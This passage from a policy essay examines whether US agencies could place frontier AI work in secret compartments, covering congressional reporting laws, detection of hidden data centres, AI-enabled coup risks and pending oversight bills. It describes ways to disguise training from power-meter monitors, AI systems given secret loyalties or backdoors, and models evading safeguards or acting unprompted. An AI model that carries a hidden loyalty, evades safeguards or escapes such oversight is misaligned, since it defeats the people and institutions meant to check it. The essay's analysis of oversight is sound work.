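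A Semafor columnist compared the process unfavorably with drug approvals and car safety tests, whose methods are public. He doubted that the government was hiding much, however, because it had not yet worked out how to evaluate the models. If he is right, the secrecy covers unfinished work, which officials often prefer not to show. This secrecy may still be harder to oversee than a SAP, because a SAP's sponsor has to identify the information, justify the protection and report to someone in Congress, while an official who doesn't publish a document has to do none of this.

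*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but that its deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the tests. If the government has classified the list of companies, it is keeping their participation secret as well as the test results.

### Jay Clayton's two jobs

On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton had become Director of National Intelligence on August 3, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and was still running that office in November, so he holds both jobs.

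The other leaders are Michael, from the Pentagon, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Force reports to the President and his chief of staff. Its first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the charter also covers how companies and agencies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could better respond with its existing powers. Trump had said he would model the Force on the Space Force, Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported, but it resembles a committee more than a military service.

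Clayton coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and also has the Director's power over CAPs, so he can put an intelligence agency's work with one of those companies into a compartment. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the Force itself can classify information or run secret programs.

He would still have to connect the work to intelligence. A commercial model isn't an intelligence source, method or activity merely because it is powerful. A version that the NSA had trained to sort intercepted messages would easily qualify. A general agreement with a lab about safety testing would be hard to justify unless the tests relied on secret hacking methods.

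His two jobs also make it harder to tell which reporting law applies. The 2022 law for leftover programs would seem to apply if the Force ran a secret project as part of the White House, but the CAP law would seem to apply if he ran it through the Director's office. Officials could choose where to run a project partly based on who in Congress would receive the reports.

### Does any public record mention such a program?

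No known public record places frontier model work in a SAP or CAP. The 2026 agreements and orders refer to classified networks, data and tests, all of which could be handled under ordinary Secret or Top Secret rules. The June memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. The annex could mention compartments or just list systems.

The lack of public reports is some evidence against an acknowledged SAP, since officials may admit that one exists and the Pentagon has been keen to advertise its AI work, but it is almost no evidence against an unacknowledged one. The formula for a search of UAP programs that finds nothing also applies here. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that an acknowledged program existed and a 50 percent chance that it would have become public if it did. Finding nothing should lower the first estimate to about 18 percent.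 For an unacknowledged program that reporters would have had only a 5 percent chance of uncovering, the estimate should fall from 30 percent to about 29 percent.

Useful evidence that a Special Access Program (SAP) covers frontier AI would have to show that the program protects a frontier model's weights, training or capabilities, for example through a budget line for training or a court filing about a contract. A document that mentions both "artificial intelligence" and "special access" would not be enough, because a SAP that protects a drone might include target-recognition software, which is AI but not frontier AI.

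### One project in five places

Suppose a company lets the government put a copy of its best model in a secure data center and train it on classified data to find flaws in foreign computer networks. Officials want the tightest protection available. The rules would depend on which part of the government hosted the project.

| Host | Governing law | Who is told in Congress | Can officials waive notice? | Who inspects the company |
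|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as a SAP | 10 U.S. Code 119 | Defense committees | They can limit report details to committee leaders, but the 30-day wait has no exception | The sponsoring service or office, for all SAP contracts by July 2029 |
| Nuclear-weapons laboratory, as a SAP | 50 U.S. Code 2426 | Defense committees | They can limit report details to committee leaders and skip the 30-day wait | The Energy Department |
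| NSA, as a CAP | 50 U.S. Code 3091a | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and the four party leaders | No, but there is no waiting period | Probably the NSA for the compartment, and DCSA for the company's other classified work |
| Commerce Department, as a SAP | 50 U.S. Code 3348 | Party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and the government oversight committees | They can leave details out of the report but must give them to the same people, and the 30-day wait has no exception | Probably DCSA |
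| White House | 50 U.S. Code 3348a | The four party leaders | No, and nobody may spend money before a briefing | Unclear, and likely to depend on which agency handles the contract |

By law, an NSA compartment would have one of the widest audiences of the five, and the White House project the narrowest. But the NSA is also part of the Pentagon, and if the Secretary of Defense made the NSA project a waived SAP, the regular reports would go only to the leaders of the defense committees. The NSA would still have a general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but the agency and the committees could disagree about whether training a model was one.

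The Commerce Department already tests frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Commerce would be the hardest department to use for a SAP, because its secretary is not one of the twelve officials who can create one. The President would have to authorize it, as he would for anyone on his staff. If Commerce kept the project secret without calling it a SAP, it is less clear whether the committees in the table would be told or only the four party leaders.

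The commerce committees handle much of Congress's work on AI companies, but they would be entitled to notice only if the Commerce Department hosted the project. The defense committees would know how to question its budget and schedule, and the intelligence committees its hacking. Neither group is chiefly concerned with how a lab's other customers might be harmed if the secret version of a model revealed a flaw in the public one.

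The inspectors would miss much of this too. Security checks matter because a thief could copy a model's weights in one go, but they would not normally show whether the model followed its operators' instructions. The June memorandum assigns the Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to write test methods for national security AI, so they would be writing the tests for projects that their own agencies might host.

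Officials might also divide the project among several agencies. The NSA has the best intercepted data, the nuclear laboratories have some of the government's largest computers, and military commanders would want to use the results. The memorandum encourages such sharing by ordering joint exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", or separate secure networks. The intelligence committees could then hear only about the data, and the defense committees only about the computers and users, even if each agency reported its own part accurately. The four party leaders in Congress would have the best chance of seeing the whole project, but no SAP law requires anyone to tell them about the Pentagon's part or the laboratories' part.

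## Would the secrecy hold, and who could still object?

The reporting laws determine who in Congress hears about a secret AI project, but outsiders might discover a large one on their own. A finished model is a file, which makes it much easier to hide than an aircraft, but the machines used to train it are harder to hide than the model.

### What outsiders could see

Researchers often measure AI computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on enforcing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each chip needs nearly twice that with the rest of its server, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 130 megawatts. Public satellite images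 show the power lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants with similar needs.

AI data centers also give off a lot of heat and need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. At that rate, computing that takes 130 MW on H100s would take about 12 MW on chips five years newer, which is close to the size that satellites might miss. A project that stayed that small would probably fall behind the frontier, because everyone else's clusters would have grown.

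Chip sales leave a trail too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and a secret cluster of 100,000 would be about 3 percent of that group. The draft treaty's notes suggest that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That would help an investigator find the buyer, which might be a cloud company with hundreds of customers.

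A government that wanted to hide the building would have several options. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip training run on the seabed is technically feasible but would be very difficult, because large runs currently need so much hands-on maintenance. Mines are easier, and ordinary industrial buildings are easier still, because deliveries and staff coming and going don't attract attention there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also concludes that inspectors would probably struggle with hidden sites whose operators are careful.

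Most of this research asks whether a foreign government could cheat on a treaty. An American agency would have an easier job, since it could build a data center openly and keep only its purpose secret. The Trump administration's defense request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is nearly seven times what Congress provided for the A-12, without adjusting for inflation. If Congress approves the money, the total could include the cost of a SAP's cluster without looking unusual.

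The number of people who would have to know is harder to estimate. By January 2007, 3,033 people had gained access to Stellar Wind, and newspapers had revealed part of it about four years after it began. A secret AI project might need fewer. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a scenario in which a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Technicians and security staff would add to that number, but the builders and the power company would not need to know the site's purpose. Colleagues would probably notice if many well-known researchers left their jobs at once and stopped answering questions about their work.

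### Hiding a version, a capability or a use

Officials could avoid most of these signs by hiding something smaller than a whole project.

| What they hide | What outsiders might notice | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| A whole project, with a large new training run | A building, power lines, heat, chip orders, missing researchers, a budget line | Researchers, operators, company leaders and the sponsor |
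| A special version of a public model | Very little, if it runs in a known data center | The team that trains and tests it |
| A capability of a public model | Other users may discover it, and rival models may catch up | Testers and some company staff |
| A use of a public model | Its effects, and perhaps the contract | The people who approve it, run it or act on the results |

A secret version of a company's AI model is probably the easiest to hide, because the company's public business explains the building, the chips and the staff. Companies already keep models to themselves without classification rules. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models, predicts that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that developers increasingly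 use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, and proposes that they disclose each model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance.

A version of an AI model made for a SAP could also miss the usual safety tests. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, points out that many company safety policies concentrate on testing before public release. A model used only inside a compartment has no public release, so its sponsor would have to decide when to test it and what counts as a pass.

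In principle, someone could detect secret training inside a known data center with a power meter on the building's supply, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes. In large-scale training, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. When a model answers users' questions, the load is irregular. The method follows the rhythm even when it drifts, and it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in simulations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

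They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each step beat the detection method, hiding up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. The test also checks whether training is the building's main workload, and the simulated data centers always had some smaller training jobs in the background. Adapting a finished model to classified data might therefore look like ordinary background activity. Most importantly, somebody has to install the meter, and a SAP's sponsor would have no reason to let an outsider do it.

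### Could a compartment concentrate power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The paper focuses on future systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. A SAP for frontier AI could put people from all three groups on the same access list.

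Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the authors' summary, gives three risk factors, and a compartment could make each of them worse:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. In a SAP, few people would see the instructions that shaped its behavior.
- Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. The people who run the program would choose who was allowed to look for one.
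- A few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A SAP is designed to give exclusive access.

The paper distinguishes the concentration of power in a few AI projects from its concentration in a few people inside a leading project. A SAP would mainly cause the second kind, because a few people would get the strongest version of the model while everyone else used the ordinary one. If the government merged several companies' work into one program, it would also reduce the number of projects.

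There are good reasons to doubt that secrecy would be decisive. The Pentagon has run SAPs for decades without producing a coup, although none of them gave their members anything like an expert workforce that could be copied at will. A company that keeps a powerful model private doesn't have to tell anyone in Congress, whereas the sponsor of even a waived SAP must tell the leaders of the defense committees. A properly reported SAP might therefore bring more outside supervision to a model that a company would otherwise keep entirely to itself.

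On the A-12, the Navy and its contractors had different interests, but both wanted the program to continue and both were slow to pass on bad news. An AI lab and its military sponsor might check each other just as weakly. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a stronger check, partly because it was public.

### The people who might refuse

AI might also remove a check that exists today because secret programs need staff. In the version of their summary posted as *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and his co-authors observe that even dictators rely on other people, since military force needs personnel and governments need civil servants. Any of those people might refuse an order or report it, but a leader could manage without them if AI systems did their work. An open program could replace its staff too, but if a compartmented program did so, nobody outside it would notice.

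A simple model gives a sense of the effect. If each of n people has the same independent chance q of refusing or reporting, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose the chance that any one person objects, q, is one in a thousand, an invented figure. Among 3,000 people, roughly the number with access to Stellar Wind, the chance that at least one objects is 95 percent. With 300 people it is 26 percent, and with 30 it is 3 percent.

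The model leaves out seniority, which mattered more than the number of people involved in Stellar Wind. Replacing a thousand analysts with AI might not have changed the outcome there, but replacing the Justice Department's lawyers probably would have, because an AI system asked for a legal opinion has no job to resign from. People in a SAP also don't decide independently, since managers select them and they hear the same explanations.

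An AI workforce could leave better evidence than a human one if officials logged every instruction, because an inspector with access could read the logs years later. A developer could also train its models to refuse illegal requests. But the sponsor of a SAP might ask for a version without those refusals, or with refusals defined by its own lawyers, and the Pentagon has already insisted on using commercial models for "all lawful purposes". The refusals therefore protect the public only if someone outside the program can check that the model still has them.

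### The case for compartments

Giving fewer people access also means fewer people could sell the model. On October 7, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and the White House budget director about spies at AI companies, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He warned that an insider could steal a model's weights, reveal how the military used it, or plant a backdoor that compromised defense systems. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage but did not identify any new spying at the companies working with the military.

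Banks fears a backdoor, and Davidson and his co-authors fear a secret loyalty. In both cases, someone with access tampers with a model and nobody notices, though the culprit differs. Vetting staff helps against a Chinese agent, but it does nothing if the person who orders the tampering also approves the vetting. A compartment would therefore need testers who did not answer to its managers.

A model's capabilities can spread without anyone stealing the model. A distillation attack copies them using only the model's answers, so anyone who can use the model could carry one out. Limiting a dangerous version to a short list of users addresses this risk directly. Supporters of a Senate bill quoted by Capitol Releases propose a much lighter measure that would let AI companies share information about such attacks without breaking competition law.

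Some tests of dangerous capabilities also require secret knowledge. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The need for clearances justifies involving the government in testing, but not telling Congress less about the results.

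Aschenbrenner made a broader argument for a government-run project. He thought the leading labs could not protect their weights or research methods from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that the government would take charge in some form by about 2027 or 2028. He also thought it dangerous to leave superintelligence to a start-up's chief executive, since elected governments have courts, a legislature and a tested chain of command. He argued that a secure lead over China would give researchers time to make the systems safe.

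Aschenbrenner's point about chief executives is strong, and it overlaps with fears about AI-enabled coups. But a government project would offer the advantages he described only if the courts and Congress could see into it. In the Stellar Wind and A-12 cases, secrecy limited what judges could decide. His security measures would tend to weaken the checks he gave as a reason for trusting the government.

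Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected rival powers to try to sabotage a crash program aimed at dominance, because its success would be too dangerous for them. If they are right, the project's size could expose it to sabotage. A foreign intelligence service has better satellites than the researchers who count data centers, and may find a large site long before most of Congress hears about the project.

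### Secrets inside the weights

Compartments depend on being able to locate a secret. A security officer can lock up a document or remove a name from an access list, but training spreads what a model learns across its weights. The Decoder reported that, until the Pentagon's new plan, models on classified networks could read classified data but did not learn from it. Software can check a user's access before fetching each document for a model to read, but it can't do this for documents used in training, because the weights don't store them as separate items.

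Language models can repeat their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by querying it. Even without the exact words, a good outside analyst could start to guess what the Navy had learned if a model trained on the wake sensor's results kept advising planners to look for foreign submarines at shallow depths.

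Besides separate versions and a short list of users, there are several possible remedies, each with a cost:

- **Keep the secrets out of training.** The model reads documents only for people who may see them. This is the safest choice, but it gives up the reason for training on the data.
- **Use one shared model with a small set of extra weights for each compartment.** Only people read in to the wake sensor could load its set. The add-on would learn nothing from other programs, so it might miss connections between them.
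- **Filter the answers.** A second program blocks replies that reveal protected facts. The filter needs to know the facts, so it becomes another secret to guard, and a clever user may get the answer in pieces.

A more mathematical remedy is differential privacy, which adds noise during training. In the simplest version, a training method has privacy level ε if adding or removing one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the model reveals almost nothing about any one document. But the secret of the wake sensor might appear in a hundred documents, and for all of them together the limit rises to e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. The method therefore works much better for medical records, where each person's secret is in one place, than for a SAP.

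Testing a model for leaks creates its own access problem, because a tester has to know a secret to recognize it in an answer. A good way around this is to plant invented facts in the training data, which testers from outside the compartment could try to extract without learning anything real. If they succeeded, the model would clearly be unsafe to share. Even if they failed, it might still reveal something they had not thought of, so the result would justify little more than adding users slowly.

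### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill covers companies that have, or are seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

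The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, companies' reports would have to include who has access to their weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and "concerning" behavior by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. The last requirement could be the most valuable part of the bill for oversight, because it covers the models' behavior as well as the company's security.

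| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company certifies that its information is still accurate | At least every 90 days |
| Company reports an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights | 72 hours |
| Company reports a material flaw in a model, or worrying behavior | Seven days |
| Secretary tells the Senate and House Armed Services Committees about an acute risk | Seven days after the company's notice |

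The bill also calls for voluntary guidance for companies on insider threats. Representative Ronny Jackson had offered a similar proposal in the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026). It had no dollar threshold but relied on voluntary guidance and a report to the defense committees by July 2028.

The Vanguard USA's account of the Senate bill mentions neither SAPs nor an exemption for them. The bill's duties depend on the company and the value of its contracts, so they would presumably apply to a lab that also worked in a SAP. The lab would at least have to report a theft of the general model used to make the secret version. But the Secretary would write the rules and could send anything about a SAP through the program's own channels.

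For a waived SAP, the bill's notice to the two Armed Services Committees would conflict with section 119, which lets the Secretary limit reports on such a program to committee leaders. The Secretary would probably tell the full committees that someone had stolen a model and leave out what the model was for. The appropriations and intelligence committees would not be entitled to the notice. More fundamentally, the reports go from companies to the Pentagon, so they would reveal little about a Pentagon official who misused a model.

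The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its sponsors might have hoped to attach it to the annual defense authorization act, but in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that act's future as uncertain. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Objecting from inside, and asking from Congress

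Two other bills would protect people who object. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees and contractors who report security flaws, lawbreaking or a failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Senator Adam Schiff proposed confidential and anonymous channels for military personnel who report misuse of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Job protection would make it easier for an engineer to speak, but if her concern was about a SAP, she would still have to find someone with access to it.

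Congress may soon ask more questions, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. For waived SAPs the change is smaller than it seems, because the senior Democrats on the defense committees are already entitled to the same information as the Republican chairs. As chairs, though, they would control the hearings and have more power to compel answers.

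On November 20, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration before answering inquiries from Congress, and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts and be barred from future work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The White House said it was protecting executive privilege from congressional leaders who were "harassing private companies". Privilege has limits and a court might narrow the order, but that could take longer than the useful life of a frontier model. In the meantime, an AI lab would have to consult the White House before answering a committee's questions about its classified work, even if that work was in no compartment.
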